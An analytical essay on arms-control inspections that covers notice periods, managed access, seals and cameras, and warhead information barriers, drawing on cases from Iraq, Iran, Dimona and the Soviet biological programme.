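Disguising evidence is usually quicker than removing it, and disguise was the only option for Dimona's underground plant in the roughly 55 days before the 1965 visit. Deleting files is much faster, and someone can do it while inspectors are still showing their passports at the gate. Visits to data centres would face the same problem.

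Removing equipment before a visit also interrupts the violator's work. If a workshop takes a week to dismantle and three weeks to reassemble, each announced visit halts production for about a month. Monthly visits would then stop the work almost entirely, even if inspectors found nothing. Moving heavy equipment creates new evidence too, such as convoys of lorries or bolt holes in a bare floor.

### Notice periods in four sets of rules

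| Rules | Minimum notice | When the host learns the location |
|---|---|---|
| New START (expired) | 32 hours before the team lands | Up to 4 hours after the team lands |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | 12 hours before the team reaches the border | With the notice |
| Ordinary nuclear safeguards, routine inspections | 24 hours for plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent; one week elsewhere; none for some visits | With the notice, or on arrival if there is none |
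| Additional Protocol | 24 hours in most cases; 2 hours for some places on a site that inspectors are already visiting | With the notice |

The two nuclear entries apply together in many countries. Ordinary safeguards cover the material a state has declared. The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, in 1997 to improve its chances of finding what a state has not declared. Inspectors use the protocol's "complementary" access to look for undeclared material or to resolve inconsistencies in a state's reports (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, 2021). The 24-hour rule applies even to places outside the state's declaration (Congressional Research Service, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*).

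The safeguards notice periods roughly follow how easily someone could move the material. At a typical power reactor, a week's notice does little harm, because the operator has to shut the reactor down and open it to take fuel out. Separated plutonium is much easier to move, since a can of it fits in the boot of a car.

The chemical convention's 12 hours sound much stricter than New START's 32, but they cover only the time before the team reaches the border. The deadlines in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allow the following sequence at an undeclared site, counted from the moment the accused state learns the location:

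- **Hour 12:** the team reaches the border.
- **Hour 24:** the state must have begun recording the vehicles that leave the site.
- **Hour 48:** the state must have brought the team to the edge of the site.
- **Hour 120:** the state must have let inspectors into the area that the accuser named.

The state can have five days' notice of entry. For most declared facilities it gets at most about 39 hours, because the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of crossing the border and the briefing may last no more than three hours.

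The sequence is weakest on the first day, because nobody has to record what leaves the site. During the second day, the state may keep the record itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video. The state can remove documents and small instruments at any time in the five days, because inspectors may not search people or private cars. After the first day, it probably could not remove a large reactor vessel for making nerve agent unnoticed.

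### Notice of a visit and notice of a site

Under New START, the host country, Russia or the United States, learned at least 32 hours ahead that an inspection team was coming, but not where it would go. Under the treaty text in NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol*, the team leader named the site within four hours of landing, and the host then had up to 24 hours to take the team there. The team could also go straight on to a second site, which it named before finishing at the first, and the host again had up to 24 hours to take it there.

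If inspectors announce a visit but not its location, a violator has to clean up more often. Suppose a country has 20 missile bases, one of them has forbidden warheads, and inspectors visit ten bases a year at random. If inspectors name the base in advance, the violator has to hide the warheads about once every two years. If they announce only that they are coming, the violator has to hide the warheads ten times a year or risk being caught.

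This works only if a violator cannot wait for the team to name a base and then move missiles out of it. New START therefore froze movements. Within an hour of learning which site would be inspected, the host had to stop missiles, and any container or vehicle big enough to hold one, from leaving. Inspectors could then read the identifying number on every undeployed missile that had been there when the freeze began.

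The freeze had gaps. Some bases consisted of several separate areas, and the annex exempted containers and vehicles on the roads between those areas until they reached the one under inspection. The host applied the freeze itself, and inspectors might not arrive until the next day, so only satellites could show whether anything had left before then. A freeze on large vehicles also doesn't cover papers or stop workers from putting up a false wall.

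The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The inspections never restarted (Council on Foreign Relations, *Nukes Without Limits*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving neither country with a legally binding limit on its deployed strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia said it would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

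The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) described their agreements as modest. The following month, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that there were still no negotiations on a successor.

The years without inspections limited what Washington could find out. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the State Department's 2024 assessment that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". That assessment relied on national technical means. No American had looked at a Russian missile up close for about four years, so its vagueness is unsurprising.

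FAS considers it implausible that the three countries will admit each other's inspectors soon, and an FAS author has proposed an agreement that would rely on satellites and other remote sensing. But satellites give advance notice too, because anyone who knows their orbits can predict when they will pass overhead. India hid preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests from satellites partly by working at night.

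### Iraq in June 1991

The ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to declare and hand over its nuclear-weapons material and equipment. Iraq did not declare the calutrons it had been using to enrich uranium. These machines use very large magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. By the time the first IAEA team arrived in May, Iraq had taken much of the equipment out of its buildings and was hiding it elsewhere.

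Intelligence photographs led a second team to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. Iraqi officials kept the team out on 23 and 25 June. They let it in on 26 June, by which time the equipment was gone.

On 28 June the team drove without warning to a military transport site near Fallujah. Guards stopped the inspectors at the gate, but one who had climbed a water tower saw lorries leaving by another exit. His colleagues chased them and photographed the calutron parts on board while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme.

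Calutrons are in the "weeks to months" row of the table, but Iraq moved these within three days. It had already done the slow work of unbolting the magnets and getting them out of the buildings, so it only had to load them and drive away. A notice period based on how long it takes to dismantle a working plant therefore gives too much time to a violator who has dismantled it in advance, although the violator can't use the plant in the meantime.

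Abu Ghraib also shows that a delay at the gate has the same effect as advance notice. A short notice period is of little use if the host can turn the team away and face only a complaint. The team succeeded at Fallujah because it had good intelligence and someone who could see the back exit, as well as surprise, and even then it got photographs but not the equipment.

### Kalaye Electric in 2003

The Kalaye Electric Company had a workshop in Tehran where Iran developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. In February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. If that was false, Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

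When inspectors first visited the workshop in March, Iran limited where they could go. It later showed them more of the workshop but refused to let them take samples until August. The IAEA reported "considerable modification" of the premises between the first visit and the sampling.

The inspectors wiped surfaces with cloth and sent the cloths to laboratories, which can identify single particles of uranium too small to see. The samples contained both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002.

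In five months, Iran removed every machine and renovated the rooms, but it did not remove all the dust. Samples of what remained disproved Iran's claim that it had used no nuclear material there. The samples also contained highly enriched uranium, but this did not show that Iran had made it. Iran said that the particles had come in on second-hand parts from abroad, and the agency later concluded that the evidence largely supported this explanation.

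Demolishing a whole site can leave inspectors with less evidence than the workshop renovation did. Between August 2003 and March 2004, Iran demolished a site at Lavizan-Shian, also in Tehran, and removed soil. The IAEA found no nuclear material in samples it took there in June 2004, but it warned that the demolition would have made any such material very hard to detect, so it couldn't say whether there had been any.

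### What eight visits are worth

If one visit is likely to miss a violation, inspectors can make more visits. Suppose they make eight, each with a 30 percent chance of detecting the violation regardless of the results of the others. The probability that all eight miss it is 0.7^8, or about 6 percent, so the probability that at least one detects it is about 94 percent.

But suppose that the violator uses one disguise throughout, and that it either fools every team or fools none. If there is a 30 percent chance that it fools none, the first visit has a 30 percent chance of finding the violation, and all eight visits together have the same chance, because the seven later teams see the same disguise as the first.

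Real cases will usually fall somewhere between these two. Suppose there is an even chance that the disguise is perfect, and that if it isn't, inspectors have a 60 percent chance of detecting it on each visit. One visit again has a 30 percent chance of success. Eight visits have a chance of 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^8), or just under 50 percent, and more visits cannot raise it above 50 percent.

The same assumption determines how reassuring a clean record should be. An analyst who initially gives a violation a 50 percent chance should lower that to about 5 percent after eight independent visits find nothing, but only to about 41 percent if one disguise could have defeated all eight.

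Advance notice makes repeated visits less independent of one another, because a host that knows the date can repeat the preparations that worked last time. The American teams went to Dimona eight or nine times on dates agreed with Israel, so one more visit on the same terms would have added little. It would have been better to change something the disguise depended on, for example by arriving in an unexpected month or taking samples where earlier teams had only looked.

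### Surprise visits

Under ordinary safeguards, the IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice. The model agreement, available on the FAS website, recommends random sampling to keep safeguards cost-effective. Random timing similarly reduces the work of inspection, because a violator has to be ready every day even if inspectors come only now and then.

Suppose a violator needs 60 days in a row for a forbidden operation, and inspectors come four times a year. If the visits are three months apart on known dates, the operation fits between two of them. If inspectors choose each date at random, the chance that at least one visit falls within the 60 days is 1 − (305/365)^4, or about 51 percent. But random dates lose this advantage if inspectors give two days' notice and the violator can clean up in one day.

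The access rule for plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges fits the evidence well. The operator of a plant licensed to make reactor fuel could secretly reconnect its centrifuges to produce uranium for weapons. In 1983 a group of countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, that inspectors who arrive unannounced can enter the centrifuge hall within two hours of asking at the gate. That gives the operator enough time to cover up confidential designs, but much too little to reconnect the hall's pipework.

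Even unannounced inspections usually give the operator some warning. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2021) requires operators to admit unannounced inspectors within two hours. In the site's English version, the two hours start when the inspectors arrive, but in its German version they start when the inspectors announce the inspection. This makes no difference if they announce it at the gate, but if someone telephones ahead, the English wording gives the operator more time.

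US rules have allowed for a further delay. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, told operators not to admit anyone claiming to be from the IAEA until the NRC had confirmed the person's credentials. Operators also had to phone the NRC promptly if an inspector arrived without notice.

International inspectors also have to enter the country, and a government that issues a visa for each trip knows roughly when to expect them. The Additional Protocol reduces this problem by requiring multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Border officials can still see an inspector arrive, though, and in a small country with one nuclear site they know where the inspector is going.

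### Resident inspectors, seals and cameras

Inspectors stationed permanently at a site don't need to give notice. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked departing vehicles that were big enough to carry a missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement began under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles and continued at Votkinsk under START until 2009.

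New START did not renew this monitoring. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START, as saying that it dated from a time when Americans worried about large stocks of spare missiles and launchers, which "has proven not to be a genuine worry". Under New START, Russia instead had to tell the United States 48 hours before new solid-fuelled missiles left a factory such as Votkinsk.

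Here the inspected side notified the inspecting side, so American satellites could look for the missile as it came out. But the United States would hear only about the missiles Russia chose to report, whereas a resident team could have seen an unreported one at the gate. A resident team is also expensive, usually has to be reciprocal, and can't monitor a second factory elsewhere.

Seals and cameras do part of the same job with fewer people, by preserving evidence between visits. A seal is a tag or wire that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a sign. Inspectors put one on a container or a door and check on the next visit that it is the same seal and still intact. Cameras take pictures at intervals or when something moves, and keep them in a tamper-resistant housing. Opening a store and removing a can might take ten minutes and leave no other trace, but a seal on the door can show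 inspectors three months later that it was opened, even if they gave a week's notice.

Seals and cameras work only where inspectors have already been, and only while the host allows them. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and then expelled the inspectors. The agency knew at once that something was wrong, but it could not stop North Korea from extracting plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods.

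Iran restricted monitoring more gradually. In February 2021 it stopped handing over recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors who return after such a gap can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but cannot tell how many it made while the cameras were off.

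### The host's reasons for wanting notice

Inspected states have good practical reasons to ask for notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must get the team into the country immediately and do everything in its power to ensure safe conduct for the inspectors and their equipment, according to Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a South African copy of the text. At the site, the host must give the inspectors a safety briefing and a map or sketch drawn to scale. Someone also has to find protective clothing that fits them and staff who can explain the plant, and the operator needs to know that the people at the gate are inspectors.

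Inspectors themselves need notice for some inspections. To check a plant's whole stock of nuclear material, they may need the operator to halt production, empty the pipes and put every container where they can weigh it. An unannounced team would spend its first few days waiting for this. The NRC's *§ 75.13 Verification*, in a version from 2008, gave American operators at least three days' notice of visits to check the description of a nuclear installation. That notice probably did little to weaken the checks, since nobody can rebuild an installation in three days.

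But much of the preparation can be done once, years before a visit. Under New START, each government approved the other's inspectors and types of aircraft in advance, and issued standing diplomatic clearance numbers for the flights. The host could also provide containers at the airport, in which the visiting side stored its equipment under its own locks and seals. With these arrangements, each country agreed to get the other's inspectors to a nuclear missile base within a day of learning which base they wanted to see. A host that asks for several weeks to arrange escorts and safety helmets at a less dangerous site should have to explain why.

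## Restricted access: what inspectors cannot see or measure on site

A host can admit inspectors immediately and still control what they learn, and which conclusions they can't reach depends on what the host restricts. The Americans who toured Dimona in 1967 could look at rooms and equipment but could not wipe surfaces for radioactive traces, so they could describe the site but could not tell what people had done there.

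| Restriction | What inspectors can no longer conclude |
|---|---|
| Closed buildings | That the whole site is free of forbidden activity, and not just the part they entered |
| Escorted routes | That the rooms they saw are typical of the rooms they passed |
| Limited hours | That a closer look would have found nothing more |
| Covered equipment | What a machine is and what it can do |
| Barred instruments or samples | Which materials are in a room, or used to be |
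| Withheld records | How much the site has produced, and when |
| Staff who may not be interviewed | Whether the people who do the work agree with the official account of it |

Inspectors can often make up for one restriction, but not for several at once. Take a plant with a large fermenter, a steel tank for growing microbes, which the owner says makes vaccine. Inspectors can estimate from the tank's size how much it could grow. A swab might show which organism it last held, and the production log might show how often it ran. A technician might explain why the building has stronger air filters than vaccine production needs. If the owner forbids swabs, inspectors can still compare the log with vaccine sales and question the technician. If the owner also withholds the log and keeps the technician away, inspectors know only that the plant has a large tank, which they may have known already.

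### Managed access under two agreements

Managed access is meant to let a host keep its secrets without depriving inspectors of the conclusion they came for. Imagine a challenge inspection of a pesticide plant, where the accusing state suspects that one vessel makes nerve agent and the company has a secret process in the same building. Under the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the dispute would go roughly like this:

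1. The company calls the building sensitive. The team has to consider this when it plans the inspection, but it doesn't have to leave the building out.
2. The team starts with the least intrusive method it finds acceptable, such as looking at the pipework from outside, and goes further only if it needs to.
3. The company covers part of the equipment, and the two sides agree on what the hosts will do on the team's behalf. An employee might take a sample while inspectors watch.
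4. If the inspectors still can't examine the vessel properly, the state must try to answer their question in some other way. It might let them hold an instrument against the cover, or show them what the plant bought and sold.
5. If that fails, the inspectors cannot force their way in, but their final report describes how much access and cooperation they received.

Inspectors are protected most by the state's duty to offer another way to answer their questions when it restricts access, but the state only has to make a reasonable effort, even if the result convinces nobody. Inspections of declared plants involve less bargaining over access. Many of these plants have a facility agreement that sets out in advance where inspectors may go, and nobody may impede them within those limits.

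Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the agency normally tells a state what seems inconsistent and lets it explain before asking for access. The state may then request managed access to stop sensitive nuclear know-how from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. It can also tell the agency in advance where it expects to make such requests. However, the arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what is needed to get "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

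At a location the state has not declared, inspectors first take environmental samples, such as dust or soil. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results do not resolve the question. A state that cannot give them access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay, at a neighbouring location or by other means. The standard text does not list national security among the reasons for managed access, but the United States reserved the right in its own protocol to exclude activities of direct national security significance.

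### Who chooses what stays closed

Suppose a store holds 10,000 sealed containers of nuclear material, and the host has secretly replaced the contents of 100 of them with something worthless. If inspectors open 300 at random, each has a 99 percent chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is about 0.99^300, or 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one falsified container.

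If the host closes 10 percent of the containers to inspectors, saying they hold material of a secret composition, it can put all 100 falsified containers in that group. The inspectors' chance of finding a falsified container then falls to zero, even if they open all of the other 9,000.

The table assumes that inspectors always open 300 of the containers that remain available, and that a host who chooses which containers are off limits includes as many falsified ones as possible.

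| Which containers are closed | Chance of finding a falsified one |
|---|---|
| None | 95 percent |
| 50, chosen by the host | 78 percent |
| 100 or more, chosen by the host | 0 |
| 1,000, chosen by lottery | 95 percent |

If a lottery decides which containers stay closed, the closures don't bias the inspection, because a random sample of the open containers is still a random sample of the whole store. A host that chooses which containers to close needs to close only the ones it has falsified, so inspectors could see 99 percent of the site and still miss every falsified container.

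Letting the host refuse access to containers after the inspectors have drawn their sample is no better. A typical sample of 300 would include three falsified containers, so the host could withdraw those three and open the other 297. The chemical convention's rule for buildings is safer, because a host that limits how many buildings the inspectors enter must still let them choose which ones.

When the host has a good reason to choose which containers stay closed, even a fairly poor test of those containers can make the inspection effective. Suppose the host keeps 1,000 containers closed but lets inspectors hold a detector against any 300 of them. One closed container in ten is falsified, and the detector identifies a falsified container only one time in five, so each reading has a 2 percent chance of exposing the fraud. The chance that all 300 miss it is 0.98^300, or about 0.2 percent. The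 test works this well because all the falsified containers are among the closed ones. A host who foresaw the test would have to move some of them back among the open ones. As with repeated visits, though, 300 readings may reveal no more than one would if the host can shield every container in the same way.

### The Soviet biological institutes in 1991

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a huge Soviet programme to develop biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had agreed to give up under a 1972 treaty. An ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of the research. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal documents in which Soviet officials discuss how to keep the programme hidden. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's talking points for an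 August 1990 meeting with the Americans (Meselson Archive) include the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and an offer of visits to any facility the Americans had named.

The offer sounded generous, but long negotiations followed over which sites the visitors would see, for how long, in what numbers and on what terms. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all the visits, thought that the delay gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, describes what happened when a British and American team visited four institutes in January 1991:

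- At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing germs as aerosols. They also argued over access to a chamber for explosive tests.
- At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, and senior officials contradicted them. Under international arrangements, only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta were supposed to keep the virus.
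- At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

The fourth institute was at Chekhov, near Moscow. On these visits the team could not work with documents, had to argue about samples, and lacked the time to investigate key questions in detail.

The team nevertheless left the Soviet institutes more suspicious. Pasechnik had told the British and American governments what the institutes did, so a refusal to open an aerosol chamber fitted what they already believed. Visitors to Dimona had no comparable account of what was behind a locked door. The restrictions at the Soviet institutes still prevented the team from getting proof. Kelly wrote that the visits confirmed British and American intelligence but produced no "smoking gun". Kanatjan Alibekov, who was on the Soviet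 side during the visits, later defected and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the team.

In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. By May 1993 negotiators had added managed access and limits on recordings and samples. Each round of visits covered four sites. Russia defined a site by its legal ownership, so visitors who wanted to see an adjoining facility owned by another organisation had to give up one of their other visits.

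The teams visited four Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At three of them they still found evidence of weapons work, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines. But Russia never let them into its military biological sites, and the arrangement petered out in 1996. Kelly concluded that managed access needs a high level of cooperation to succeed, and that a host who abuses it creates more suspicion. Managed access is therefore least useful with the governments that inspectors distrust most.

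### Iraq's presidential sites in 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. According to Diamond and Leklem's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*, by late 1997 UNSCOM wanted to search Saddam Hussein's presidential compounds for documents and computer data. Iraq refused, and the United States prepared to bomb the country.

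UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a compromise in Baghdad on 23 February 1998. The text, in Annan's *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*, provided for "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" but set special procedures for eight presidential sites. Iraq had defined the sites. A UN team then measured them and counted about 1,058 structures, according to a United Nations (1998) press briefing.

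The detailed rules in Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* were not especially restrictive. At least two senior diplomats had to accompany each team as observers, and the team had to consider any Iraqi comments before entering a building. The inspectors chose the date and time, and the rules set no minimum notice.

The first visits took place between 26 March and 2 April. Charles Duelfer, the American who led the experts, described them in Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*. His team briefly visited about 1,000 buildings in eight days. If its three entry teams shared the work equally, each visited about 40 buildings a day. There were often five or more Iraqis for every inspector, and inspectors sometimes asked them to wait outside because the crowd made serious work impossible.

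Iraqi officials objected to aerial photography, satellite-positioning equipment, detailed sketches of buildings and the examination of computers. They dropped most of these objections, but only for the visit in progress. They also insisted that a diplomat be present in every building, which the rules did not require. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Ends Visits to Presidential Sites in Iraq* reported that Iraq opened parts of the main palace in Baghdad only to Duelfer, two other senior experts and the leader of the diplomats.

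The inspectors found no forbidden material, but the buildings were nearly empty. The sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers. Iraq had known for more than a month that the inspectors were coming. It said it had emptied the buildings because it expected an air strike, which was believable because the United States had been threatening one. But the inspectors could not tell what the buildings had held before.

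Duelfer stressed that the visits were meant to survey the buildings and establish the right to enter them, and that they were neither a search nor a surprise. The team corrected the boundaries of four sites. But Iraq maintained that it had agreed only to a limited series of visits, so the inspectors left without a settled right to return.

The palaces may never have hidden any weapons. After the American-led invasion of 2003, a team that Duelfer eventually led found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s. If the team was right, Iraq's obstruction in 1998 mainly stopped it from proving its claim that it had none.

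### Parchin in 2015

The IAEA suspected that Iran had once tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Inspectors had never entered the building, and satellite pictures showed extensive work there from early 2012. In 2015 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan to settle questions about past weapons research. Diplomats quoted in AP's *UN agency* (2015) said Iran would accept an investigation at Parchin only if its own people took the samples, a job the agency's experts usually do themselves.

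On 21 September 2015, Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, announced that he had been inside the building the day before (Amano, 2015, *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*). He said that it was empty and showed signs of recent renovation. Before his visit, Iranians had wiped surfaces there to collect samples. Amano vouched for the samples and said that the agency had monitored the process.

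Accounts conflict on whether IAEA inspectors monitored the sampling at Parchin. Reuters' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* reported that Western diplomats had said IAEA experts would be there to watch the Iranian technicians. The Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site* quoted a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation as saying that its experts had done the work "in the absence of IAEA inspectors". Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, went further in The Times of Israel's *Iran* and denied that any inspector had supervised the sampling.

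Most of these statements can be true if the inspectors watched remotely. *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015) reported that the agency had used video, still cameras and GPS tracking. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also describes inspectors directing the work without being present. Najafi's denial contradicts Amano unless Najafi was denying only in-person supervision.

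Remote monitoring can show that a technician wiped the right wall and that nobody swapped the cloth afterwards, but it is a poorer substitute for an inspector who notices fresh plaster and decides to sample behind it. However, more than three years of building work had probably destroyed more evidence than the Iranian technicians could have missed. Dust at the Kalaye workshop had survived five months of renovation, but people had used uranium gas there for years, and a few explosive tests might have left much less.

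The laboratories found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. In a footnote to its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the IAEA judged this too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material. The agency also rejected Iran's explanation of what the building had been for. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims*, which quotes the footnote, treats the results as a retreat from the agency's accusations. The Washington think tank FDD drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), citing a newspaper report in which American officials linked the particles to past weapons work. Two particles cannot settle the disagreement, and the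 renovation had removed the best chance of finding more.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Warheads are unusually hard to inspect because the object inspectors need to identify is secret. A good gamma-ray detector would reveal the composition of a warhead's plutonium and perhaps something about its design, but without any detector, inspectors could not rule out that a container held only scrap.

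American and Russian inspectors largely avoided the problem by using neutron detectors only on objects that the host had declared to be non-nuclear. If the host was telling the truth, the detector found nothing unusual and revealed no secret. But this method can't confirm that an object is a warhead, which inspectors would need to do if two countries agreed to dismantle warheads as well as missiles.

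In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to develop information barriers for this purpose. The equipment takes a full measurement inside a shielded enclosure and shows inspectors only an agreed answer. In a typical design, one detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from a closed container. A computer uses them to calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in plutonium made for weapons. A second detector counts neutrons, from which the computer estimates the mass of the plutonium. If the ratio is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1, and the mass is above a separate agreed limit, a green light comes on; otherwise a red light does. The computer then erases the measurements, so the inspectors never learn how far the object was from either limit.

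A lump of weapons plutonium would also turn the light green, even if it had never been in a warhead. Engineers can catch more substitutes by comparing each object with a template, the recorded radiation pattern of a genuine warhead. But then inspectors have to be sure the warhead used to make the template was genuine, and somebody has to store the secret template safely between inspections.

Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter that would carry secrets away, while the inspectors fear that the host can turn the light green with a concealed switch. A device that either side built alone would therefore worry the other. Once the device has measured a warhead, the host is also unlikely to let the inspectors take it home and examine it.

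One solution is for the two sides to design the device together, from simple parts, and make several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random to measure the warhead and take some of the others away to dismantle. If the host has rigged one copy in ten, the inspectors have a 10 percent chance of picking it. If it has rigged most of them, the inspectors will probably find a rigged one among those they dismantle, as long as they can recognise the tampering. The host can also examine copies before the measurement. Inspectors can test the chosen device with radioactive sources for which they know the correct result.

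Britain and Norway began working on such equipment together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain is not allowed to help it learn how to make them, so they practised with radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check warheads without recording secret design information. Neutrons pass through the object into a set of detectors. The host has preloaded each detector with a secret count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. If the totals are the same, inspectors learn that the object matches the reference warhead, but nothing about its design. A fake produces visible differences between the totals. The inspectors decide at random which preloaded set goes with which object, so the host can't prepare a special set for a fake.

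No treaty has yet relied on information barriers to verify warheads. They also work only for questions the two sides have agreed on beforehand. A device that checks for plutonium would not reveal a door in the wrong place or a technician who contradicts the director.

### The espionage objection

More access helps inspectors find violations, but demanding it can prevent an agreement that would have given them some access. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for spying. The talks also stuck on other points and failed to produce a complete ban, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests,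 and the two countries later conducted more than a thousand of them.

The same article describes an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also show it where to strike in a war. If any access sufficient to confirm compliance would also reveal too much, the two sides won't agree. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this depends partly on the technology. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, so inspectors have to go inside and ask questions, and they may learn commercial secrets.

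The fear of spying is sometimes justified. According to the Acronym Institute, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, complained on television in April 1998 that UNSCOM was essentially an Anglo-American operation. He had reasons to discredit the inspectors, but in March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence services had used UN inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. This gave every later host a reason to refuse equipment it could not examine.

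The fear can also do harm when the risk is small. In February 1994 Russian experts visited two American sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which resisted until Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to compromise commercial interests. Yet Pfizer's reaction, and later that of the American drug industry, contributed to the US government's decision in 2001 to reject an inspection protocol for the biological weapons treaty. A British company, Evans Medical, had a much easier time when Russians visited its Liverpool site in March 1994. Government advisers helped it handle the Russians' requests, and it showed that it was not making weapons.

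The espionage objection is therefore a good argument for limiting how much inspectors see, but a poor one for letting the host choose what they see. If one of ten rooms contains a violation, the host can hide it by opening only the other nine. If the inspectors instead choose three rooms on the day, they have a 30 percent chance of picking the one with the violation, and the host reveals a third as much.

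## Undeclared sites and inspections on suspicion

Better access to a site helps only if inspectors know the site exists. A government that wants to cheat and expects thorough inspections at its declared plants has good reason to build an undeclared one elsewhere.

An analyst might think there is a 30 percent chance that a country is cheating, and that a violator would use a declared site one time in five and an undeclared site otherwise. If inspectors check every declared site perfectly and find nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 26 percent. If the inspections are so good that no violator would use a declared site, the estimate should stay at 30 percent, however many clean results come in. Inspecting declared sites is still worthwhile because it forces a violator to pay for a second plant and find separate material for it, though Iraq was willing to do both in the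 1980s.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material. Its main research centre was Tuwaitha, a large complex south-east of Baghdad. Inspectors went there about twice a year to check the fuel for two research reactors. The fuel contained highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. The inspectors' last visit before the Gulf War was in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and they found all the fuel there.

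In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists had been developing calutrons to enrich uranium. They had also separated a few grams of plutonium, some of it from undeclared uranium they had secretly irradiated in one of the reactors the inspectors visited. The inspectors had no routine right to enter the other buildings. They went to the agreed "strategic points" where Iraq kept its declared material, and at the time they didn't wipe surfaces to test for traces of other material.

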